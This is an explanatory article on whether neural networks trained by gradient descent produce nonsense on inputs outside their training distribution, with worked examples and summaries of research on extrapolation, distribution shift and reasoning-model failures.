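# Do neural networks trained by gradient descent drift into nonsense outside their training distribution?

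## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that stand for an image or a piece of text, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and puts out other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Gradient descent is a procedure that sets the weights so that the outputs match a set of examples. People then use the network on inputs that differ slightly or greatly from those examples.

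People disagree about how networks behave outside their training distribution. In a 2018 comment reprinted in the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. Many machine learning researchers hold a looser view, that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often wrong with high confidence. This differs from a drift into nonsense because erratic behaviour doesn't tend toward any particular kind of output. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes the looser view as the prevailing one, but its own experiments suggest a third possibility, that outputs drift toward a bland constant.

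### How gradient descent fits a network

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter, work through a model small enough to follow by hand. It sorts film reviews into positive and negative using two counts, the number of positive words (x₁) and the number of negative words (x₂). The model multiplies each count by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

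z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then squeezes z into a probability between 0 and 1 that the review is positive.

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how bad a prediction is. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and the review is positive, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the review is negative, the right answer got a probability of 0.30, and the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.2.

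Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight it computes the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Jurafsky and Martin take a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones, start every weight at zero and set the learning rate to 0.1. The model's initial probability that the review is positive is 0.5. The slopes of the loss are −1.5 and −1.0 for the two weights and −0.5 for the bias, so one step moves them to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. For the same review, z is then 0.70, the probability rises to 0.67 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40.

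The step also put a positive weight on negative words, because this one positive review happened to contain two of them. For a review with no positive words and twenty negative ones, z is 2.05, so the model gives it an 89% probability of being positive. A few negative reviews in the training data would correct that weight. But gradient descent would still be adjusting the function at the training examples, and what the function does elsewhere would still be a by-product of the same weights.

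A neural network stacks many units of this sort in layers. The two-count model's loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent can reach from any starting point, but a network's loss has many dips, and gradient descent may settle in one that is not the lowest.

### From scores to probabilities

A model with more than two labels puts out one score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

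pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model does the same with its whole vocabulary, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a label and giving it a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show the arithmetic with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text.

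Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" will divide all the probability between them even when the picture shows a teapot. The probabilities also depend only on the gaps between scores. Multiplying the four scores above by ten raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, with no new evidence. A probability of 0.95 means the gap between scores is wide, but it doesn't show whether the training data held anything like this input.

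### The training distribution

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a model's training examples came. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over a finite sample from it, with the aim of lowering the average over the whole distribution too. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the standard terms "empirical risk" for the sample average and "risk" for the average over the whole distribution. A low average loss on a large fresh sample from the training distribution is good evidence that the average loss will be low on future inputs from that distribution, but this reasoning doesn't apply to inputs from a different one.

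An extreme case in the same chapter shows how badly it fails. Suppose the photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, so that "cat" now means dog. Nothing in the images reveals the change, and no method could adapt to it. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the old and new data relate. The most widely studied assumption is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as when a model trained on photographs of cats is tested on cartoons of cats. Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change, as when a disease becomes more common. Under concept shift, the meaning of the answers changes, as with the names for soft drinks across American regions.

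An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. This is a matter of degree, so researchers need a way to measure it. Kang and colleagues, who assume covariate shift, trained a second, simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot separate them, and a score of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. They also point out that a high score does not always mean the inputs are difficult for the network. A test set made up of one narrow kind of training image would score high because it is easy to pick out, but the network would probably handle it well.

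Statisticians can correct for some covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. The correction fails for an input that the training distribution could never have produced, because the required weight is infinite.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Several later arguments turn on how far training has moved a model, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

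KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

*Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the formula through surprise. The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the KL divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who expects the distribution Q when the true distribution is P. It is zero when P and Q are equal.

Take an invented chatbot that answers a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. After some further training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. With the trained model as P and the original as Q, the divergence is

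0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

Swapping the two models gives a divergence of 0.511, so the order matters. The difference grows as the change becomes more extreme. If the trained model always answers "yes", the divergence from trained to original reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69. The divergence from original to trained is then infinite, because the original often gave an answer that the trained model never gives.

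In the trained-to-original order, the number grows large when a model starts to produce what it almost never produced before. A model that always gave an answer which the original gave one time in a million would score 13.8. The number does not depend on the quality of the answer. A chatbot that has moved to "always yes" is as far from the original as one that has moved to "always no", whichever of them is right.

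Ordinary training also lowers KL divergence. For a fixed body of data, the average logarithmic loss and the divergence from the data to the model rise and fall together (lecture slide, *Kullback-Leibler Divergence D(p||q)*). Each term in the divergence is weighted by its probability in the data, so a passage that never occurs in a language model's training text adds no term for the word that should follow it. The film review with twenty negative words likewise added no term.

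### Four ways of leaving the distribution

Sometimes the world changes while the network stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, but the real patients it would be used on would not have differed in these ways. This shift would have occurred without anyone choosing patients to fool the test.

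Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and the same calculus gives the slope with respect to the pixels of an image. An input found by searching with this second slope is an optimised input. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how such a search can find a change to the pixels that is too small for people to notice but makes a classifier confidently wrong. Even high accuracy on natural photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on optimised inputs, because the search selects for inputs the classifier gets wrong.

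Training can also shift the distribution of a model's own outputs, even when the prompts stay ordinary. After learning to predict text, a chat model is usually trained further to raise a score, often one meant to reflect people's preferences. If another network computes the score, the replies may also fall outside that network's training distribution. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), an automatic check scores only the final answer, so the text before it gets no direct reward.

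The remaining route is a loop in which a model's outputs become its inputs. During training, a language model always receives the correct preceding text, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. In use, it receives its own earlier words, so one odd word becomes part of the context for the next. Slower loops run through the outside world. If a lender notices that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts lending on that basis, all its applicants will soon be wearing Oxfords. Developers create a similar loop when they train new models on text generated by older models.

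Findings about one way of leaving the training distribution do not carry over to the others. Kang and colleagues found that a classifier of handwritten digits moved toward a constant prediction as they rotated the digits further. When they applied a gradient-based attack to such a classifier, its predictions were farther from that constant than they were on normal digits, even though the attacked images counted as more out-of-distribution.

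### What can come out

"Nonsense" covers several different results. For example, a railway company might train one model on its customers' emails, both to sort them into complaints, refund requests and timetable questions, and to draft replies.

If the model files a sarcastic email about a "wonderful" four-hour delay as a timetable question, it has made an ordinary error. The email is of a familiar type, so a test on held-out emails would have included such mistakes in the error rate. In brittle failure, the model fails on some OOD inputs, but the failures don't get worse in any orderly way as the inputs get stranger. For example, it might send emails typed entirely in capitals to the wrong department but send emails full of spelling mistakes to the right one.

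Now the company starts to receive emails in Finnish. Whatever they contain, the model returns 60% complaint, 30% refund and 10% timetable, the proportions in the training data. It has reverted to the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the model ignored its input.

In coherent misgeneralisation, a model behaves competently and consistently but follows the wrong rule. This looks healthier than producing nonsense and may do more harm. Suppose every refund request in the training data quoted a ticket number, few other emails did, and the model learned to treat a ticket number as a request for money. When the company starts printing ticket numbers in the footer of every email, the model writes polite, well-organised letters granting refunds to people who asked about the timetable.

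The drafts can fail by repeating themselves or by being meaningless. A repetitive draft repeats "We apologise for the delay" over and over until it reaches the length limit. A meaningless draft may never repeat itself, as in "Platform gently the invoice of seventeen whom", which is made of real words but conveys nothing.

Only some of these amount to degeneration, which is movement toward constant, repetitive or meaningless output as distance, optimisation or repetition increases. A constant answer is degenerate because it doesn't depend on the question, but it isn't necessarily absurd. Kang and colleagues built a task in which a model earned 1 point for choosing the right label out of ten, lost 4 for a wrong one and scored 0 for declining to answer. Always choosing the same label earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. As they added noise to the images, a model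 that predicted these rewards declined more and more often, as a careful person would. A standard classifier, trained only to name the right label, almost never declined. The training loss determined whether the constant output each model fell back on was prudent.

### Can, tends, must

The claim has a weak, a middle and a strong version, and people often argue for one with evidence that fits another. The weakest is that a network can produce nonsense outside its training distribution. One well-documented case is enough to prove this, even if someone searched for it deliberately.

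The claim that networks tend to produce nonsense outside their training distribution describes a pattern under stated conditions. Supporting it requires inputs that were not selected for their failures, some measure of distance or pressure, and a result that changes with that measure across different models and data. Kang and colleagues offer this type of evidence that predictions revert to a constant, using eight datasets of images and text and three loss functions. They also report exceptions, which a claim about a tendency allows. When they tested a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces, its predictions moved toward the constant as they blurred the pictures but away from it as they added speckled noise. The network guessed higher ages for the noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles.

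Showing that nonsense must occur requires a theorem whose assumptions hold for networks that people actually use. Kang and colleagues prove that the output shrinks if the internal signals from OOD inputs fall outside a narrow set of directions, but their proof covers only a simplified family of networks under an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They hypothesise that the signals do fall outside those directions, and support this with measurements. Some unavoidable errors are easy to find but minor. For example, the classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" must misdescribe the teapot whatever its weights are.

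The flipped-label argument proves that no learner can guarantee success on arbitrary new data. The most likely confusion is to take this as proof that every learner will fail on the new data it is given. A network with no guarantee may still classify the cartoon cats correctly.

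## What a trained network computes far from its data

A network produces an answer for any input of the right size, however strange. The shape of its answers far from the training data depends heavily on its activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its weighted sum before passing the result on. The best-studied one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

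ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

### The last piece has no end

In a network with one input x and one layer of these units, each unit's output is zero on one side of some point and a sloping straight line on the other. The network adds these outputs in different proportions, so its graph is a chain of straight segments with at most one kink per unit. With two inputs, the graph is a sheet folded into flat pieces. Extra layers add more folds, but the pieces stay flat, even with thousands of inputs.

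Training moves the kinks to where the data bend. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted twelve-unit networks to the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. As they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the gain came from better placement.

A kink beyond the edge of the data would not lower the loss, because there are no examples there to fit. Past the outermost kink, no unit switches on or off, so the last segment continues indefinitely in a straight line. Suppose a ReLU network fits x² closely between −1 and 4, and its last segment has a slope of 8, the slope of x² at x = 4. The segment starts at (4, 16), so its formula is 16 + 8(x − 4), or 8x − 16.

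| x | Right answer (x²) | Network's answer (8x − 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 64 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 784 |

At x = 100 the network's output is less than a tenth of the correct value, and the error keeps growing as x increases. But the error is predictable, because the network's outputs on the last segment lie on a straight line and any two of them determine the rest. The output also keeps changing with the input, so it hasn't degenerated into a constant.

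The last piece also extends forever when the network has many inputs, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Multiplying every number in an input by a larger and larger factor moves the input along a straight ray away from the origin. The network has finitely many flat pieces, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a piece can never re-enter it. The ray can therefore change pieces only a finite number of times, after which it stays in one piece forever.

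In practice, a ReLU network's predictions become nearly linear along a ray almost as soon as it leaves the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to predictions outside that range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved a rate for an idealised case, a two-layer network of infinite width trained on squared error with infinitely small steps. At distance t along a ray, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

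Xu and colleagues prove that the same idealised network converges to the correct function everywhere when the target is linear, provided the number of examples keeps growing and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input variables to one sign, or held one constant, the errors outside the training data became much larger. They compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing. The networks failed to extrapolate on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

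The shape of the predictions far from the data depends on the activation function. Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² between −3 and 3 with sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, and the network's predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models, gave straight lines again. The GELU network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. The correct value at both points is 40,000.

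### Confidence that grows with distance

Linear extrapolation is worse in a classifier because it can make the network nearly certain of a label without any more evidence for it. Multiplying every pixel of a picture by a factor a adds no evidence of a cat, but on a ReLU classifier's last linear piece, each label's score is a straight-line function of a. In an invented example, the scores are 2a + 1 for "cat" and 1.5a + 3 for "dog". The softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, which is 0.5a − 2. When a is 4, the gap is zero and each label gets 50%. "Cat" gets 95% when a is 10 and the gap is 3, and 99.97% when a is 20 and the gap is 8.

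Hein and colleagues prove that the network's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray, so long as no two labels' scores have identical slopes on the final piece. They then measured how much they had to scale up random noise for networks to reach 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 28.1 for house numbers. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common remedy for overconfidence, but confidence still approaches 1 farther out. Training the networks to give every label equal probability on noise raised the factor for digits to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but the factor for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred labels, stayed at 9.9.

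This meets the definition of inevitable degeneration, because along each ray the output settles on one label with complete certainty, whatever the training data were. However, the input has to grow without limit, and pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images. Even so, when Hein and colleagues scaled up noise until the network was confident and then forced it back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave nearly all of it more than 95% confidence.

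By contrast, their networks were less confident on unscaled noise than on real test images. The digit network's average confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.46, and the CIFAR-10 network's fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Both were still far too confident on noise, since complete ignorance among ten labels would mean a confidence of about 0.10.

### Drift toward the best blind guess

Kang and colleagues found this cautious movement across their eight datasets. As the OOD score rose, the average distance between the predictions and the optimal constant solution fell. A deployed model could plausibly encounter many of the shifts they tested, such as sketches in place of photographs, clip art in place of product pictures, and skin images from patients in another country. One test, on Amazon reviews, is weaker evidence for a tendency because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified,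 in order to make the shift larger.

The three losses matter because each has a different optimal constant. For the logarithmic loss, it is the proportions of the labels in the training data, and for squared error, it is the average target. The third loss trains a network to predict both a value and a margin of uncertainty, and its optimal constant is the average value with a wide margin. The predicted margin widened as the inputs became less like the training data, whereas it would have shrunk if the outputs had been fading toward zero.

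Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the network's internal signals. After training, each layer's weights are sensitive mainly to the few directions that signals from training inputs occupy. Signals from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each later layer passes on less of them. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the network's output came close to the optimal constant.

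Suppose 70% of the training pictures show cats and the rest show dogs. The biases alone put the cat score 0.85 above the dog score, which softmax turns into a 70% probability of "cat". A clear photograph of a dog lowers that gap by 4, to −3.15, and the probability of "cat" falls to 4%. If a strange drawing of a dog lowers the gap by only a quarter as much, the gap is −0.15 and the probability is 46%. If an input doesn't change the gap, the probability stays at 70%.

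The biases may not encode the best constant prediction. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analysed, the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples that are hardest for the network to separate. It matches the best constant prediction if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

The abstention task, with its rewards of +1, −4 and 0, shows how a designer can use the drift. Choosing a label has a positive expected reward only if the label has more than an 80% chance of being right, and a blind guess among the ten labels has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The optimal constant for a network that predicts these rewards is therefore −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, so the network declines as its predictions drift toward those values. On four image datasets, its rewards under shift were much closer to those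 of an ideal policy, which the researchers had tuned on the shifted data, than to those of an ordinary classifier.

### Why some outputs grow and others fade

Rocha and colleagues argue that a network's outputs diverge far from its training data in some settings and stay bounded in others. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, normalisation layers limit the size of internal signals, and high-dimensional inputs can push a network toward an output determined almost entirely by its biases. A network that predicts an unbounded quantity from a few inputs, without normalisation, has none of these restraints, and its output diverges.

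This explains why some outputs stay finite, but not fully why they approach the optimal constant. Softmax outputs are always bounded, but scaling up the input still pushes the probability of one class towards 1. The drift towards the constant also doesn't require normalisation, since Kang and colleagues found the same fading signals in networks without it.

How an input differs from the training data probably matters more. Multiplying all the pixels by ten keeps the pattern that the weights respond to and strengthens the signal, while rotating or blurring a picture disturbs the pattern and weakens the signal. The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report fit this explanation. The optimised inputs and the speckled faces, which moved predictions away from the constant, produced stronger internal signals than ordinary inputs. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*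 (2026) offers a related account based on training gradients, in which inputs outside the directions that the training data populate receive only "weak or ambiguous corrections" from training.

Normalisation determines whether a network's output can grow without limit. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Making the input larger then has almost no effect. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such layer in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every possible input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on gradient descent as well as the architecture, because other weights fit the data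 equally well but still produce unbounded outputs.

Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a structural measurement of proteins and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training set. The plain network explained 31% of the variation in the measurement, and networks with layer normalisation explained 50%. The two did almost equally well on proteins of familiar size. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction can still be a bad one, for instance when the true trend continues in a straight line. They also suggest that the number of input dimensions matters because their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that point in broadly similar directions, whereas most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles when there are very many dimensions.

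A bounded output can level off at an extreme value instead of approaching the average. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can learn to continue a mathematical function from a few examples in the prompt. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) reports that their predictions stop at fixed upper and lower limits, apparently set by the largest and smallest values in training. The limits were about ±13.7 for a larger model and about ±12 for a smaller one. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same limits for curved functions, whatever examples the prompt contains. The output becomes constant, as it does in the sigmoid network, but at a value that would be a poor blind guess.

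### What language models fall back on

Language models are first trained on a huge body of text and then finetuned on a smaller set of example answers. This complicates the idea of a single optimal constant. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what the constant becomes in Llama 2 7B, a small model by present standards.

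Researchers finetuned a language model on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. In one version of the data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to questions outside the model's knowledge were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward half B and half C. When the answers to the unfamiliar finetuning questions were evenly spread, the predictions moved toward an even spread. The model was falling back on the distribution of answers to unfamiliar finetuning questions, which can differ from the average over all its finetuning data.

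A model also learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions when its finetuning data attached that answer to unfamiliar questions, but not when the same number of "I don't know" labels were scattered at random. Rewards worked too. Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters averaged −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

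These experiments used questions of a familiar form about unfamiliar facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues write that models tend to give nonsensical replies when a prompt falls entirely outside the finetuning distribution, but they did not study that case. Their result therefore explains fluent false answers better than nonsensical ones.

### Does a model need the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues use the failures of extrapolation to argue for a much stronger claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. On this view, even a close approximation can be trusted only where there was data to fit it to. A ReLU network can extend |x| correctly to any distance because that function consists of two straight pieces, but it must fail to extend x², however much data it gets. The thesis accounts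 for the mixture of successes and failures that Xu and colleagues found, which a general shortage of data or scale would not.

In a harder test, Rocha and colleagues trained models on the function sin(x² + y²), using points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin. A program that searched through possible formulas recovered the exact one. At distances up to 4, a group of neural networks had errors above 4, although the true values lie between −1 and 1. Because the function repeats, the training data and the recovered formula together determined the answers to 56% of these distant queries. A method that flags inputs far from the training data still rejected those queries. However, the search relied on a list of permitted operations, and it no longer found the right formula when the researchers removed sine from the list.

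One part of the thesis is hard to dispute: data from a limited range can't by themselves settle how a curve continues. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare sin(x) with a polynomial that stays within about 1% of it between −π and π. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the measurements contain random noise of size σ, and the two curves differ by at most ε on average (in the root-mean-square sense) over the training range, then for at least one of the curves the chance of identifying it correctly from n measurements is no higher than

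Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, that is 60%, little better than tossing a coin. Cross-validation and held-out tests on the same range are subject to the same limit.

The word "only" is harder to defend. Aguilar and colleagues trained an ordinary network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it from π to 3π. Its average error was 156% of the average size of the true values. When they gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3%, the same as inside the training range. The new inputs repeat every 2π, so the test points fell among values the network had seen in training. This partly supports Rocha and colleagues, because someone had supplied the exact periodic structure, but the network that used it was still a fitted approximation.

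A model can fail outside its training range even when the data is given in a form that makes the pattern simple. Aguilar and colleagues took noisy samples of x² between 1 and 2 and asked for predictions up to 10. On logarithmic scales x² becomes a straight line, and a simple straight-line fit had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, had an error of 85% when given the same logarithms, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training answers.

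TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, is the case that fits the thesis least well. Given only values of sin(x) from the training range, it continued the curve with an error of 8.9%. But it also continued values from the polynomial roughly as a sine wave, with an error of 99.8%, so it hadn't identified the rule from the data. Its pretraining seems to have left it with a bias toward repeating patterns, which happened to suit the sine curve.

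Whether this counts against Rocha and colleagues depends on what "generalise" means. Their thesis is close to true by definition if generalising means returning the exact value at any distance from the training data, but approximations sometimes generalise in the weaker sense of being accurate enough to use on a particular range of new inputs. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they name results that would refute it. One is a fitted approximation that agrees exactly with a rule its architecture can't represent, even on test inputs chosen to make it fail. An approximation with an error of 8.9% would not refute the criterion, but it would be accurate enough for many forecasts.

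## Failure on ordinary changes in the input

Most unfamiliar inputs that a deployed network receives are only slightly unusual, such as a photograph from a different camera, a longer question or a rare word. Nobody chose them to make the network fail, so they can show whether networks tend toward nonsense, provided someone examines the wrong answers as well as counting them.

### New photographs, old labels

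Much of the early evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, and from the smaller CIFAR-10. Some researchers made test sets such as CIFAR-10-C by adding artificial fog or noise to the original test pictures or changing their brightness. Others built new test sets, such as ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Networks were noticeably less accurate even on these close copies.

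The drop turned out to be regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on old and new data. They stretched both scales with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the models then fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and for 99.0% among CIFAR-10 models tested on foggy pictures. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data would get 78% on the new data, one with 95% would get 87%, and one with 99% would get 97%. Longer training or more examples moved a model along the line without changing the line itself.

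Methods that don't use gradient descent fell on the same lines, including nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the training pictures most like it. Whatever makes re-collected photographs harder to label isn't specific to neural networks.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no such line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that models sort by whether they contain a tumour, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

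Shortcut learning could explain this spread. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it, like the desert behind a camel. One network might detect tumours by the shape of the cells and another partly by the shade of a hospital's dye, and the two would seem equally accurate until they were tested at a hospital that used a different dye. Miller and colleagues found that heavy data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures) reduced the spread considerably, but they did not trace the spread to a particular shortcut.

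These studies report only accuracy, so a husky labelled "malamute" and a husky labelled "teapot" count as the same error. The results show how often ordinary changes cause mistakes, and that the rate is often predictable, but not how absurd the mistakes are. These classifiers also can't produce gibberish, because they can only choose from a fixed set of labels.

### Longer inputs and new combinations

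A model that writes its answers can fail in more ways. One standard test, length generalisation, measures whether a model can handle inputs longer than any in its training data. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) is named after a ranking of formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to process them. According to Rocha and colleagues, the study covered 20,910 models, and the type of architecture predicted which ones would generalise. Some never got beyond trivial performance on the new inputs, however much data and training time they had. This is strong evidence of failure, but it doesn't show what the failing models wrote.

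Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, includes some of the models' wrong answers. They trained small models from scratch to control exactly what the models had seen, using two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

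The models got every answer right on combinations of operations from their training data. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, they got the whole chain right 0.01% of the time. The printed failures look like this:

| What was new | Task | Correct steps | Model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | HUSP: rotate, rotate | UHFC, HUSP | UHFC, HFCU |
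| Letters | NNNQ: shift, rotate | NNQN, AADA | AACE, NNPR |
| Length | IGLLQ: rotate, shift | VTYYD, TYYDV | TYY, TYYV |
| Missing instruction | AAAT: rotate | NNNG | NGNGY |

In the first case, the model had trained only on "rotate, then shift". When told to rotate twice, it rotated and then shifted, and did both correctly. In the second, it had trained only on letters from the first half of the alphabet. Its first step wrongly gave AACE, but it then rotated AACE correctly to get NNPR. In the third, it dropped a letter to produce a four-letter answer, the length in its training data. Only the fourth comes close to nonsense. The model had trained only on pairs of instructions, and when given just one, it produced an answer of the wrong length with nearly random letters.

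Most of these errors apply a familiar rule in the wrong place, so they are closer to coherent misgeneralisation than to degeneration, although Zhao and colleagues call such reasoning "fluent nonsense". Further training also corrected these errors quickly, even when the unseen combination made up only about 0.015% of the added data.

They also offer a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, then with probability at least 1 − δ

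test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. This limits how badly a model can do after a small shift. It doesn't show that a model must do badly after a large one. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least B, and the loss could never have exceeded B anyway.

The experiments test the claim more directly, but on models trained on very narrow data. A model that has only seen "rotate, then shift" can ignore the instructions and still be right every time, so nothing in its training shows that they matter. The result with three of the four pairs is harder to explain this way, because there the instructions did vary. Zhao and colleagues found much the same when they finetuned two larger pretrained models on the letter tasks. On new combinations, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%. Finetuning on one narrow task may have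 taught these models to follow a template, so the scores are weaker evidence about general-purpose models that haven't been finetuned this way.

### The dispute over harder puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested general-purpose reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks and began to fail at eight. All the models' accuracy collapsed to near zero beyond some size, and near that point they also wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had room for longer ones.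 Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

*A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the result as very bad news for language models, since a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the game. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test measured the ability to write out long lists. When asked instead for a short program that solves 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered with very high accuracy. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles in the original test had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted that puzzle to smaller sizes. They note that models already failed at three pairs of travellers, which takes only 11 crossings.

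Most of the wrong answers were long stretches of correct work with a mistake in them. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude made its first illegal move around move 100 of 1,023. In River Crossing it did so after about four moves, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes the failures on larger puzzles as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences. Repeating a position is a mild form of degeneration, but a single illegal move among legal ones is closer to a slip.

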